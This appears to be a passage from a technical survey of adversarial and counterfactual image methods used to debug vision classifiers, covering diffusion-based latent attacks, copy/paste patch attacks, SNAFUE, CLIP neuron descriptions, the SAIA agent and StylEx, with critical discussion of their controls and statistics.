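Newer attacks can include a selection step that is easy to overlook. In *Concept-based Adversarial Attack*, Zhang, McDonagh and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Stable Diffusion XL, a diffusion model, on pictures of one subject, such as a particular corgi. Their attack generates several new pictures of the subject at a time to fool a classifier and keeps the best. If one picture in ten succeeds, the chance of at least one success in twenty attempts is 1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88%. The 88% is a fair measure of the threat, because an attacker needs only one picture that works, but the 10% better measures how often the classifier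 makes this mistake.

The selection rule can also affect the true label. When several pictures rank the target class equally high, one of the rules that Zhang and colleagues use keeps the picture for which the classifier is least confident in the target. They do this to remove pictures that have drifted too far from the original subject. Choosing the most confident error would tend to favour pictures that really look like the target.

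### A crane that resembles a pufferfish

One disguised patch looked like a crane but had "pufferfish" as its target. The ResNet-50 also labelled it a crane when the patch filled the whole image. But the patch had some of a pufferfish's colouring and patterning, and it would be only 56 pixels across in a photograph 224 pixels wide. At that size, the details that identify a crane may be hard to see while the pufferfish-like pattern remains.

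Casper and colleagues suggest that the attack exploited this difference in size. The disguise terms are computed on an enlarged copy of the patch and the attack term on the small one, so a patch can satisfy both by looking like different things at different scales. One remedy is to apply the disguise terms at the pasted size as well, though this might weaken the attack.

They concede that the more a patch resembles its target, the less disguised, and arguably the less adversarial, it is. They also point out that a resemblance is much easier to see once someone has named it. A fairer check would be to show people the patch at both sizes and ask what it depicts, without mentioning pufferfish.

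### Why several goals weaken an attack

Attacks that had to be universal, robust to transformations and disguised at the same time were generally less successful, took longer to make and needed more screening. This is because the terms of the loss function can conflict. Suppose that making a patch spinier lowers the attack loss by 1.0 per unit of change but raises the disguise loss by 0.8. The total loss falls by only 0.2, so the search moves only weakly toward spinier patches, even though they would be the best way to fool the classifier. It uses other features that conflict less with the disguise but may also be less effective.

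The other goals exclude features in a similar way. Blur removes fine patterns, and averaging over photographs rules out features that work only on a banana. *UV-Attack* (2025) describes the same conflict in patches made with a newer generator, Stable Diffusion, to fool person detectors. Guidance, a setting that makes the picture follow its prompt more closely, gave more natural dogs and horses, but the attack loss fell more slowly. With the "horse" prompt, the guided search was ahead at first, but the unguided search ended with the stronger attack.

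Some loss of strength is acceptable in a debugging tool, because a weaker patch that shows an unexpected feature is more informative than a strong one that depicts the target class. The extra screening is a more serious drawback, since a person has to do much of it.

### Training a classifier on the attacks

Casper and colleagues also tested whether training on these attacks protects a network. They chose five pairs of similar classes and made sets of 1,024 images, split evenly between the two classes. Half the images in each set contained an attack, so the network could not use the presence of a patch as a clue. They trained the network to choose between the two classes. The table gives the gain in accuracy in percentage points.

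| Class pair | Channel | Region | Patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great white shark / grey whale | 49 | 29 | 38 |
| Alligator / crocodile | 13 | 29 | 60 |
| Lion / tiger | 29 | 28 | 63 |
| Frying pan / wok | 32 | 39 | 68 |
| Scuba diver / snorkel | 42 | 36 | 69 |
| Mean | 33 | 32 | 60 |

The overall mean is 42 points, but the design is narrow. Choosing between a lion and a tiger is much easier than choosing among a thousand classes, and random guessing would be right half the time. Casper and colleagues do not report attacking the retrained networks again, so a new search might find a different feature that works just as well.

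The patch results are also hard to interpret. Four of the five gains are above 50 points, which would be impossible if the network had labelled the unattacked half of the images correctly before training, because it would have started with at least 50% accuracy. Either the scores cover only attacked images or the network did badly on the clean ones too, and it is unclear from the paper which. The experiment is reasonable evidence that a network can learn to ignore the features in a given set of attacks, but it does not show whether the network would resist new attacks. Alcorn and colleagues found that training on unusual poses helped mainly with the objects included in the training, which is a reason to doubt that it would.

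### Latent attacks with newer generators

Casper and colleagues expected the quality and speed of the generator to limit their method. Since then, most researchers have moved from BigGAN and its relatives to diffusion models. The survey *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026) describes DiffAttack as the first method to make adversarial examples with a diffusion model. DiffAttack works backwards from a photograph to a latent from which the model can reconstruct it, then adjusts that latent until the reconstruction fools a classifier.

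*Latent Transfer Attack* (Shaar, Shaulov and colleagues, 2026) uses only the part of Stable Diffusion that compresses a photograph into a latent and reconstructs the photograph from it, skipping the slow noise-removal steps. The search takes 150 steps. Each step averages the loss over four random resizings and crops, much as the BigGAN attack averages over transformations. Every ten steps, the search also smooths the change to the latent.

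Pan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *IDATA*, keep the noise-removal steps but reduce the memory they need. Tracing a gradient through these steps normally requires storing every intermediate picture. They made the steps exactly reversible, so the computer can recalculate each picture instead of storing it. Peak memory fell from 37.9 to 13.1 gigabytes.

*NatADiff* (Collins, French and colleagues, 2025) generates a new picture instead of editing an existing one. It guides Stable Diffusion partly with the name of the true class and partly with a prompt that joins the true class and the wrong class, such as "toilet paper and tiger". Gradients from a classifier push the picture further towards the wrong class. These gradients are calculated on transformed copies of the picture so that the search adds visible features instead of pixel noise.

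All three methods can be prepared on a ResNet-50 and then tried on other networks. The table gives the average percentage of images that those other networks misclassified. The last column gives the result for DiffAttack in the same paper.

| Attack | Wrong answers from other networks | DiffAttack, same test |
|---|---|---|
| Shaar and colleagues | 88.7% | 45.9% |
| Pan and colleagues | 62.7% | 60.9% |
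| Collins and colleagues, similar target class | 64.3% | 41.6% |
| Collins and colleagues, random target class | 51.8% | 41.6% |

DiffAttack's score ranges from 41.6% to 60.9%, although it starts from the same type of network each time. The papers use different victim models and settings, so scores can be reliably compared only within a row. The figures for random targets also count any wrong answer as a success, which is much easier to achieve than the chosen class.

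Shaar and colleagues' result is the most striking, especially on ViT-B/16, a vision transformer. Their attack succeeded 71.3% of the time there, compared with 49.5% for the best alternative. But it made larger changes than most of its competitors. The method uses only a penalty to enforce its nominal limit of 16 steps on the 255-step brightness scale. The reported image quality implies a typical change of about 20 steps, compared with 11 to 14 for the pixel-level attacks. Compressing and restoring the photograph accounts for about 13 steps, before any attack. Some of the attack's advantage may therefore come from making larger changes.

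People usually noticed the changes. Eight participants judged 19.0% of the attacked images to be originals, compared with 57.0% for DiffAttack and 91.5% for untouched photographs. Visible changes would not be a problem for debugging if people could describe them, but participants only judged whether each image was original or modified. The changes are smooth, mostly coarse and concentrated on the main object, which makes them harder to filter out than pixel noise but no easier to describe in words.

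Both groups also found that making the images look better reduced attack success. In Shaar and colleagues' experiments, smoothing the latent lowered average success from 96.8% to 82.0%. Pan and colleagues say that restricting their attack to coarse patterns improves transfer, but in their ablation the restriction lowered average success from 67.1% to 64.4%. It did make the attacked images more similar to the originals.

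Collins and colleagues' pictures are easier to read because they can contain recognisable parts of the wrong class. The researchers were looking for mistakes like one ResNet-50 makes on a real photograph, where it labels a school bus beside snowbanks a snowplough. Average success rose from 52.1% to 69.5% as they increased the weight of the joint prompt from 0 to 0.5. At high weights, however, some pictures contained both objects and others showed only the wrong one, so the classifier's answer was partly or entirely right, much as with the pufferfish-like crane.

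They therefore chose a weight of 0.2 and asked 22 people about pictures from 148 easily recognised classes. The participants saw the true class in 91% of cases, the wrong class in 7% and neither in 2%. This is better evidence for the labels than a similarity score would be. Even with the weakest classifier guidance they tried, the networks misclassified about a third of the pictures, compared with 5.7% of real photographs. Some of the attack's successes may therefore be ordinary mistakes on generated images, and there is no control run of Stable Diffusion without the attack to show how many. Each picture took about 103 seconds to make.

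*Let the Carrier Carry the Attack* (Jiang, McDonagh and colleagues, 2026) uses FLUX, a newer image generator, to put the attack into a separate object. The method adds this object, called a carrier, to the background, then guides the whole picture towards the target class. It scales each update to a fixed overall size, so a larger change to the carrier leaves less for the main subject. For example, if the gradient has a size of 3 on the subject and 4 on the background, the subject's share of the update is 3/√(3² + 4²) = 0.6. Adding a carrier with a gradient of size 12 reduces that share to 3/√(3² + 4² + 12²) ≈ 0.23.

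This looks promising for debugging, since the feature that fools the classifier would be a distinct object that someone can point to and remove. However, none of these newer methods searches for a single feature that, like the BigGAN patches, works across many photographs, so a carrier found in one picture may not reveal a general weakness. Jiang and colleagues also compared carriers from another class that moderately resembled the target, carriers from another class that resembled it more closely, and carriers that depicted the target itself. The more a carrier resembled the target, the better the attack transferred to other networks, so the carriers that transfer best are the least informative for debugging.

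## Testing the explanation on real objects and new images

The patches that Casper and colleagues used to make a ResNet-50 label bees as flies contained coloured circles. But the search could also adjust everything else in the patches, so, as they acknowledge, a fainter pattern that people overlook may have caused the error.

### Pasting in a photograph of a real object

A copy/paste attack tests the description with an ordinary photograph, which has not been tuned to the network. The researcher looks through the synthetic patches for something that resembles a real object, pastes a photograph of that object into photographs of the source class, and checks whether the label changes. Casper and colleagues did this with a traffic light, which changed the label from "bee" to "fly". Such a result makes it much less likely that the synthetic patches work because of a hidden pattern.

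The researchers tried up to ten natural pictures for this attack and pasted the chosen one into 50 photographs of bees. They showed the six photographs in which confidence in "fly" rose most, along with the average confidence for those six. Even if all six were classified as "fly", the error rate over the 50 photographs could be anywhere from 12% to 100%. The test therefore shows that the network makes this mistake, but not how often, and the researchers call it a proof of concept.

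The result also tests the description only partly, because a traffic light has a dark upright casing as well as coloured circles, and it may cover part of the bee. Any of these could have contributed to the change of label.

### Why a control object and fresh photographs are needed

In an invented example, an engineer tests ten objects with coloured circles on the same 50 photographs of bees, and each object has a true 20% chance of changing the classifier's label from bee to fly. On average, an object will succeed on ten photographs, with a standard deviation of √(50 × 0.2 × 0.8) ≈ 2.8. If the results for different objects are independent, the best of the ten will typically succeed on about 14 photographs by luck alone. The engineer picks that object, a traffic light, and reports a success rate of 28%, which would look like 100% in a figure showing only the six best photographs.

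The engineer then pastes the traffic light into 200 new photographs of bees, and does the same with two controls of the same size in the same positions.

| Pasted into 200 new photographs of bees (invented numbers) | Labelled "fly" |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 (2%) |
| Plain grey rectangle | 24 (12%) |
| Traffic light with its lamps painted out | 30 (15%) |
| Traffic light | 40 (20%) |

On the new photographs, the success rate falls from 28% to its true value of 20%. The classifier also labels 2% of the unaltered bees "fly", so the traffic light adds 18 percentage points. The grey rectangle alone adds 10 of these, probably by covering part of the bee. The casing adds 3 more, and the coloured lamps add the remaining 5. If the classifier labels 14 photographs "fly" only with the lamps visible and 4 only with the lamps painted out, the margin of error on those 5 points is about 4 points, so the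 colours may hardly matter.

Without the controls, the engineer would have tried to make the network ignore coloured circles, when its main weakness was with partly covered bees. Pasting in a different object with coloured circles, such as a few snooker balls, would also be useful, because the description is about coloured circles in general, not traffic lights.

### Earlier ways to find an object

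Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, had already used a control of this kind. They recorded about a million activations from InceptionV1, an older ImageNet network, on training photographs, and mapped what the network responds to by placing similar activations near each other. They then drew a synthetic picture for each small region of the map. To compare two classes, they arranged the pictures by how strongly each favoured one class over the other.

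In a comparison of "grey whale" with "great white shark", one of the pictures on the shark side looked like a baseball. The network seemed to use the same detector for red stitching on a white ball and for white teeth in a pink mouth. Pasting a small baseball into a photograph of a grey whale changed the label to "great white shark", and a larger baseball changed it to "baseball". Pasting noodles into a picture of a frying pan also moved the classification towards "wok", though less effectively.

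They then measured how often such patches work by pasting ten of them into 1,000 training photographs for each pair of classes. The label changed to the target class in about two out of five cases, and in about half when they chose the best corner and the most effective size. They also pasted in patches of random noise, to check that the label wasn't changing just because the objects covered the whale. This is a good control for covering, but not for adding a second object to the scene. Pasting in an unrelated object, such as a teacup, would control for that.

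Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, looked for objects by describing single neurons. They studied the 512 neurons in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained to recognise scenes. For each neuron, they marked the places in the photographs where its activation was in the top 0.5%, and compared these with places that people had labelled with concepts such as "water". The score was

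IoU = (area covered by both) / (area covered by either).

A search combined the concepts with AND, OR and NOT to raise this score. It described one neuron as "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". Allowing up to ten concepts per formula raised the average score from 0.059 to 0.099, which is still a loose fit.

Some formulas contained concepts that should not matter for the scene, and Mu and Andreas used these to edit photographs by hand. One neuron, which responded to water that isn't blue, contributed to "swimming hole". When they made the water blue, the ResNet-18 classified the image as "grotto", as did at least two of the three other networks they tried. Another neuron contributed to "clean room" but also responded to ice and igloos. Pasting an igloo into a corridor changed the ResNet-18's classification to "clean room", but not those of the other networks. Mu and Andreas infer that the grotto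 error comes from biases in the shared training data and the igloo error from a quirk of one network. Testing other networks is an easy way to distinguish these causes, which may need different remedies, because new training photographs might fix the grotto error but a quirk could reappear in another form after retraining.

They also varied the size and position of the pasted pictures. The igloo worked quite reliably unless it was too small, while an attack that changed "street" to "fire escape" was less reliable. They did not measure success across many photographs, and they warn against treating the formulas as causal proof. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, add that such formulas describe only a neuron's highest activations. A neuron could influence the classifier's answer through weaker responses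 that its formula leaves out.

Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, replaced the formulas with ordinary phrases. Their method, MILAN, collects the image regions *E* that activate a neuron most strongly and looks for the description *d* with the highest value of

log *p*(*d* | *E*) − λ log *p*(*d*).

The first term favours descriptions that people would give to those regions, and the second penalises descriptions that people would give to almost any neuron. Hernandez and colleagues report that they repeated Mu and Andreas's robustness tests and got similar results.

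"Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features" also tested some of MILAN's descriptions of neurons by deleting the neurons described. The researchers trained a ResNet-18 on ten classes, with the correct class name written in the corner of half the photographs. Its accuracy was 58.8% on test photographs with random class names in the corner and 69.9% on photographs without misleading text. MILAN identified 300 neurons that responded to text, and deleting 13 of them raised accuracy by 4.9 points. The researchers had deleted the least important neurons first, so they repeated the test with the same ordering but without using the descriptions, and accuracy rose by less than 1 point. This makes it likely that the descriptions identified neurons that cause the errors. However, the researchers used the misleading photographs to decide how many neurons to delete. When they made that decision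 without those photographs, the gain was 3.1 points.

A neuron's description can suggest an unwanted association, but it does not specify what to add to an image of a bee to make a network classify it as a fly. Casper and colleagues therefore compared their patches with class impressions, which are synthetic images optimised to make a network as confident as possible in one class. They found little resembling a traffic light in the class impressions for "fly". Pasting in a blue object could make the network classify an Indian elephant as an African one, but the class impressions for African elephants were no bluer than those for Indian elephants.

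A likely reason is that a class impression shows what is typical of flies, much of which is also typical of bees. A patch optimised on photographs of bees shows what to add to such a photograph to get it classified as a fly. The comparison favours the patches, though, because the researchers searched the class impressions for features that the patches had already revealed. A fairer comparison would also paste in the objects that the class impressions suggest and count the errors.

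### SNAFUE

All these methods required a person to look at pictures and decide which object to try. *Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks* (Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) automated this step with a method called SNAFUE (Search for Natural Adversarial Features Using Embeddings). The paper used SNAFUE to attack a ResNet-18 classifier trained on ImageNet.

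1. Synthesise. SNAFUE makes 30 synthetic patches that turn the source class into the target class, and keeps the ten most effective.
2. Embed. It passes these patches and 265,457 natural pictures through the victim and records the activations in the layer just before the output. This list of activations is a picture's embedding.
3. Match. It keeps the 300 natural pictures whose embeddings are most similar to those of the synthetic patches. It leaves out any picture for which the target is among the victim's ten likeliest classes.
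4. Screen. It pastes each of the 300 into 50 photographs of the source class and keeps the ten that raise confidence in the target most.

The similarity between two embeddings *u* and *v* is the cosine of the angle between them, *u* · *v* / (‖*u*‖ ‖*v*‖), which is 1 when they point in the same direction. SNAFUE gives less weight to activations that vary a lot among the ten synthetic patches, so the match depends mostly on what the patches have in common. The weight is one minus the ratio of the standard deviation to the mean, or zero if that is negative. For example, an activation with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5 gets a weight of 0.75.

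Matching saves a lot of computation. Pasting every natural picture into 50 photographs would take about 13.3 million classifications for each pair of classes, while screening 300 pictures takes 15,000.

The researchers first tried to reproduce the nine successful copy/paste attacks on ImageNet networks that they knew of, three each from Carter and colleagues, Hernandez and colleagues, and the 2021 work that produced the bee example. SNAFUE found successful natural patches for all nine, usually with features similar to the ones people had found. The whale and bee attacks were found on other networks, so some of these weaknesses are probably common to several ImageNet classifiers.

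They then ran SNAFUE on 5,000 pairs of classes, pairing each of the thousand ImageNet classes with the five classes that the victim network most often confused it with. They calculated a patch's success rate as the share of photographs the network labelled as the target class with the patch, minus the share it labelled that way without the patch. Of the 50,000 natural patches, 3,451 (6.9%) had a success rate of at least 50%. Many of the results are easy to describe. For example, pictures of cats made the network label envelopes as cartons, and pictures of young children made it label tandem bicycles as tricycles. The researchers attribute these errors to biases in the training photographs, and others, such as pictures of red and orange cars producing the label "fiddler crab", to the way this network represents images.

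For comparison, the researchers cut patches from the centre of photographs of the target class and screened them in the same way, and 10.4% reached a success rate of 50%. SNAFUE's patches were therefore about two-thirds as likely to reach this level as pictures of the target, although SNAFUE excludes pictures that the network associates with the target. This control does not show how much the matching contributes, which the researchers could have tested by screening 300 randomly chosen natural pictures for each pair. They also appear to have chosen and scored the patches on the same 50 photographs per class, so the success rates are probably somewhat too high.

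SNAFUE did much worse when the classes were unrelated. The researchers tried to make the classifier label ten kinds of clothing, which often appear with people, as ten kinds of traffic object. Only one of the 1,000 natural patches succeeded on at least half the photographs, although the synthetic patches usually did. About 54% of the natural patches worked on at least one photograph, which shows isolated errors but not a general weakness. Either the natural pictures lacked whatever made the synthetic patches effective, or the synthetic patches relied on something that real objects do not have. In these cases, a description of the classifier's weakness based only on synthetic patches would be unreliable.

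Even between similar classes, the patches can be hard to interpret. In an attack that made the classifier label redbone hounds as vizslas, another brown breed, several of the patches contained brown animals, eyes, noses, blue backgrounds or green grass, and it was not clear which of these mattered. Another attack made it label hippopotamuses as Indian elephants, but the patches showed African elephants, so they revealed little that was unexpected. Making more synthetic patches hardly improved the results, and the researchers suspect that the patches are redundant and may miss other weaknesses.

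The researchers also tried to automate the final description by using one program to caption each patch and ChatGPT to summarise the captions. The summaries correctly identified the cats and the children. But for a set of black and white birds that made the network output "killer whale", the summary mentioned birds but not their colouring, which was probably the important part. Research with human subjects has found SNAFUE useful compared with other tools, but people still have to interpret its pictures.

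### Misleading images from the words for CLIP's neurons

Another approach starts with words and makes pictures from them. CLIP is a widely used model that turns images and text into lists of numbers in a shared space. It classifies a photograph by comparing the photograph's list with the lists for phrases such as "a photo of a dog" and choosing the closest. *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP* (Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt, 2024) used this shared space to describe CLIP's neurons in words.

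They measured how each neuron affects the output through the attention layers that follow it. For a given neuron *n*, this effect is close to a single direction *r*ₙ in the shared space, and it is significant for fewer than 2% of images. Because texts also have directions in this space, *r*ₙ can be written approximately as a weighted sum of a few of them:

*r*ₙ ≈ Σ γₙⱼ *t*ⱼ,

where *t*ⱼ is the direction of word *j* and γₙⱼ is its weight. One neuron's words included both "yacht" and "cabriolet". Such overlaps are a possible source of errors, because a picture of one thing can activate a neuron that also counts as evidence for another.

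Suppose an attacker wants pictures of dogs that CLIP labels as deer. The direction from "dog" to "deer" is *v* = *t*(deer) − *t*(dog). Gandelsman and colleagues select the 100 neurons that align most strongly with *v*, whether positively or negatively, and give each word the score

*w*ⱼ = Σ γₙⱼ (*v* · *r*ₙ),

summing over those neurons. A word scores highly if it has a large weight in neurons that push the answer towards "deer". A language model then writes scene descriptions that include a dog and some of the 25 highest-scoring words, but nothing related to deer. An image generator draws the scenes. The attack doesn't optimise the pictures against CLIP, so they are unlikely to contain hidden noise tuned to it.

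The table gives the average number of images out of 100 that fooled CLIP when it had to choose between the two classes. One baseline took its words from random neurons. Another took the words whose directions were most similar to *v*, without using neurons.

| Pictured class → wrong answer | Random neurons | Similar words | Gandelsman and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog → deer | 0.3 | 3.3 | 22.7 |
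| Bird → frog | 0.3 | 5.0 | 8.0 |
| Ship → automobile | 1.3 | 1.3 | 7.0 |
| Ship → truck | 0.0 | 0.0 | 5.7 |
| Horse → automobile | 1.0 | 1.0 | 5.3 |

The random-neuron baseline is a strong control because it uses the same language model and image generator and also adds odd objects to the scene. It almost never fooled CLIP, so the choice of words evidently matters. For birds and frogs, however, the advantage over similar words was only 3 images, and the standard deviations over three runs were 4.5 and 2.9.

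A person removed images that contained the wrong class or lacked the right one. This helps keep the labels correct, but the person should do it without knowing CLIP's answers, since they could easily be more lenient with an ambiguous image of a dog if CLIP had classified it as a deer. Each scene also combines several words, so an image that fools CLIP doesn't show which word caused the error. Gandelsman and colleagues used heatmaps to show that the added objects contributed most to the wrong answer. Regenerating the scene with one object replaced would test this more directly.

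### An agent that tests its own explanations

*Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025) introduces SAIA, a system that automates the whole process, from forming a guess to testing it. SAIA uses a language model (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is much weaker than today's models) to write and run experiments on a classifier or object detector. It needs only the scores from the model being tested, not its internal settings.

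SAIA starts with a target concept, such as "teddy bear", and can retrieve the photographs that score highest for it. It lists hypotheses about what else raises the score, then tests them by generating new images or editing existing ones. For example, it might change only the colour of a suit in a picture. After several experiments, it settles on a description, such as "the model prefers teddy bears in educational settings."

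The next stage tests that description on new images. A separate copy of the language model writes ten prompts for pictures of the object with the attribute and ten for pictures of the object without it. An image generator makes the pictures, and the vision model scores them. If the two groups' average scores are too close, SAIA receives the images and scores, revises its hypotheses and runs more experiments. In the teddy bear example, the highest scores went to pictures of a child interacting with the bear, not to educational settings in general. SAIA usually stops after two to four rounds, with a maximum of ten.

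The self-test includes both new images and a comparison without the attribute, but repeated attempts give a bad description more chances to pass. A worthless description that predicts "high" or "low" correctly half the time would have a 2% chance of getting at least 15 of 20 images right in one test, but a 19% chance of doing so at least once in ten independent tests. An engineer should test the final description on another set of images before acting on it.

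### 130 models with simulated flaws

To check whether SAIA's descriptions are correct, Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues built 130 models with known flaws. The flaws were 18 kinds of reliance on the object's colour, material or state, its setting, or the age or gender of a person with it. In about 30 models, they reversed a stereotype, for instance by making an apron detector give higher scores when a man wears the apron.

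Each model combines an object detector with a second program that checks for the attribute, so these flaws are built in rather than trained into a network. If the object is absent, the model returns a low random score. If both the object and attribute are present, it returns the detector's full score. If only the object is present, it reduces the score by an amount that depends on a parameter α between 0 and 1.

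The paper defines α inconsistently, describing it as a multiplication factor but also stating that a higher α means a stronger reliance. Multiplying a detector score of 0.8 by α = 0.9 gives 0.72, which would be a weak reliance. The appendix describes α = 1.0 as no discount, which fits multiplication, but it also describes values above 0.5 as high to extreme discounts. The results make most sense if the model multiplies the score by 1 − α. Then α = 0.9 reduces 0.8 to 0.08 and α = 0.5 reduces it to 0.4, which agrees with the finding that flaws were easier to detect at 0.9.

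The researchers compared SAIA with three other methods. The first, in the style of MILAN, described the highest-scoring images without running experiments. The second, based on an earlier agent called MAIA, ran experiments but did not test its conclusion. The third ran ten such agents and kept the best description. The main measure was predictiveness, the share of 20 new images whose high or low score could be correctly predicted from the description. SAIA's predictiveness rose over successive rounds and exceeded that of the other three methods at both strengths of reliance. Its advantage over the best of ten agents suggests that revising a description helps more than trying again.

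Predictiveness is very similar to the test SAIA uses to improve its own descriptions, so this measure favors SAIA. In a more independent comparison, GPT-4 judged which of two descriptions was closer in meaning to the known flaw. With α = 0.9, it preferred SAIA's description 59% to 62% of the time, depending on the competing method. Equally good methods would each be preferred 50% of the time, so SAIA's advantage is real but modest.

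Combined flaws were harder to identify. The researchers built five models that required two attributes together, such as a wooden bench on a beach, and SAIA found both attributes in four of them. In five other models, either attribute was enough, and SAIA found both in only one. It concluded that the bench model of this type preferred traditional park benches in natural settings. The MAIA-style agent did not find both attributes in any of the ten models.

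SAIA also depends on what its image generator draws. In one test, SAIA examined a tie detector biased toward men, and the researchers controlled how often the generator drew a man when SAIA's prompt said "a person". SAIA found the bias every time but needed more rounds when the generator mostly drew men. This makes sense because an experiment cannot show that gender matters without pictures of women in ties.

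The simulated flaws are a useful test because the correct answer is known, but they are probably easier to find than many learned ones. In most of the models, a short written phrase specifies the attribute that the second program looks for, so those flaws are easy to name. A trained network may rely on a mixture of features that no phrase describes well, and this benchmark does not test how SAIA would handle that.

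### Reliances found in CLIP and YOLOv8

Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues also ran SAIA on two widely used models with no planted flaws. SAIA reported that CLIP relies on classrooms to recognise teachers and on traditional laboratories to recognise scientists. It also reported that YOLOv8, an object detector trained for driving scenes, gives higher scores to pedestrians near crosswalks and to cyclists seen from behind or at a 45-degree angle.

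The researchers then selected real photographs with and without each attribute. The table gives the average scores, listing the score for photographs with the attribute first. CLIP's scores measure the similarity between an image and a phrase, so they are not comparable with YOLOv8's detection scores.

| Model and concept | Generated images | Real photographs |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, teacher | 0.22 / 0.17 | 0.25 / 0.23 |
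| CLIP, scientist | 0.22 / 0.16 | 0.21 / 0.17 |
| CLIP, wine glass | 0.27 / 0.21 | 0.21 / 0.20 |
| YOLOv8, cyclist | 0.35 / 0.32 | 0.18 / 0.03 |
| YOLOv8, pedestrian | 0.54 / 0.33 | 0.49 / 0.07 |

All five differences have the same sign in real photographs as in generated ones. But the differences for "teacher" and "wine glass" are small, and hard to judge without knowing how much the scores vary between photographs. The differences for YOLOv8 are much larger in real photographs than in generated ones, so something besides the named attribute may contribute to them.

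Relying on a feature is also not always a flaw. A classroom is often the only visible sign that an adult is a teacher, so CLIP can reasonably use it. A crosswalk is a better example of a spurious feature, which is correlated with a class in the training data but does not define it. Someone crossing the road elsewhere is still a pedestrian, and a car needs to detect them.

However, the photographs with crosswalks may differ in other ways that raise the detection score, for example by showing people closer to the camera or in better light. A more decisive test would be to paint out the stripes in photographs of people on crosswalks and measure how far the scores fall. As a control, the researchers could paint out an equally large area of road elsewhere in the same photographs.

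## Using counterfactual images to explain a decision

A counterfactual image is an edited version of an image, as close to the original as possible, that receives a different prediction. It can suggest which feature to investigate, whereas painting out a crosswalk tests a feature that someone already suspects. If a classifier labels a face "young" but labels the same face with a frown "old", the absence of a frown may be part of the reason it labeled the original "young".

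*Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks* (2025) gives a short recipe for finding one. The search starts from the latent code *z* from which a generator *G* redraws the photograph, and repeats the step

*z* ← *z* + η ∇*f*(*G*(*z*))

until *f*, the classifier's confidence in the new class, reaches a chosen threshold. This rule contains no penalty for distance. The result stays fairly close because the search starts from the original's own code and stops at the first image that passes the threshold. A higher threshold makes the difference easier to see, but also gives the search more room to change things that don't matter.

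### One search, two purposes

BoundStyle, the attack on face recognition, follows a gradient through a generator's code in much the same way. Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, writes both kinds of search as a single problem, which is to find the input *x′* that minimises

*d*(*x*, *x′*) + λ *d′*(*f*(*x′*), *y*).

The first term measures how far the input has moved, and the second how far the model's answer is from the desired answer *y*. The number λ sets the balance between them.

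Freiesleben argues that attacks still differ from counterfactuals because an attack has to make the model's answer wrong, not just different. The second difference is that a counterfactual has to be as close to the original as possible, whereas an attacker can accept a larger change as long as the model makes a mistake.

Freiesleben's main example is a bank whose software refuses someone a loan. A counterfactual explanation might be that the software would have accepted her with €5,000 more in salary and one fewer outstanding loan. Accepting her with those finances might well be correct. In an attack, she claims to have two more pets than she has, which the bank probably won't check. She gets the loan even though her finances are the same.

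The same distinction applies to the 0 that Li and colleagues edited until MobileNet-V2 labelled it a 7. If people now see a 7, the edit fails as an attack but is still a valid counterfactual, because it shows a change that is enough to produce the label "7". If people still see a 0, the edit is both a valid counterfactual and a successful attack, and it reveals a mistake by the classifier.

The word "close" in this definition is vague. The idea comes from the philosopher David Lewis, who analysed "if *S* were the case, *Q* would be" by asking what happens in the most similar possible world where *S* holds. As Freiesleben notes, Lewis conceded that this similarity was underspecified. Similarity between images is just as hard to specify, since shifting a dog slightly to the left changes thousands of pixels but hardly anything a person cares about. Distance in a latent code often matches human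 judgement better, but it depends on what the generator has learned.

*Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples* (Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues, 2021) identifies conditions under which popular methods for generating counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples are equivalent. Calling a method an explainer therefore does not guarantee that its images explain anything.

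### StylEx

A generator trained only to draw realistic pictures may not be able to vary the property that a classifier uses. *Explaining in Style* (2021), by researchers at Google, therefore uses the classifier when training the generator. Its method, StylEx, is based on the image generator StyleGAN2. An encoder compresses a photograph into a code, and StylEx appends the classifier's output for that photograph. It then converts the combined code into style coordinates, which are numbers inside the generator that often each control a single visible property.

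Training rewards pictures that look real and resemble the original photograph. It also adds a penalty when the classifier treats the redrawn picture *x′* differently from the photograph *x*:

Σ *C*ₖ(*x′*) log( *C*ₖ(*x′*) / *C*ₖ(*x*) ), summing over the classes *k*,

where *C*ₖ is the classifier's confidence in class *k*. Suppose a classifier is 95% confident that a retina is diseased, but only 5% confident after the generator has redrawn it without the damaged spot. The penalty is 0.05 log(0.05/0.95) + 0.95 log(0.95/0.05) ≈ 2.65, compared with 0 for a picture that gets the same answer. The generator therefore has a reason to learn to draw the spot.

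StylEx then ranks the style coordinates. To find out what makes a classifier call faces "old", it works through three steps:

1. Take faces that the classifier does not label "old", raise and lower each coordinate in turn, and record how much the score for "old" changes.
2. Keep the coordinate and direction with the largest average effect, ignoring any coordinate that raises the average score in both directions.
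3. Set aside the faces on which that change had a large effect, and repeat with the rest.

The third step makes the list more varied. Suppose glasses and wrinkles both have large effects on the same 60 of 100 faces, and grey hair affects the other 40. After choosing glasses, StylEx removes those 60 faces from consideration, so it chooses grey hair next even if wrinkles had a larger average effect at the start.

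To measure how much the classifier-based training helps, the researchers changed up to ten top-ranked coordinates for each of 1,000 images and counted how often the label flipped. For comparison, they used the same ranking procedure with an ordinary StyleGAN2.

| Classifier | Ordinary generator | Generator trained with the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived gender | 82.7% | 83.2% |
| Perceived age | 93.0% | 93.9% |
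| Cats and dogs | 15.7% | 25.0% |
| Wild cat species | 18.9% | 66.7% |
| Healthy and sick leaves | 58.2% | 91.2% |
| Retinal disease | 0.0% | 100% |

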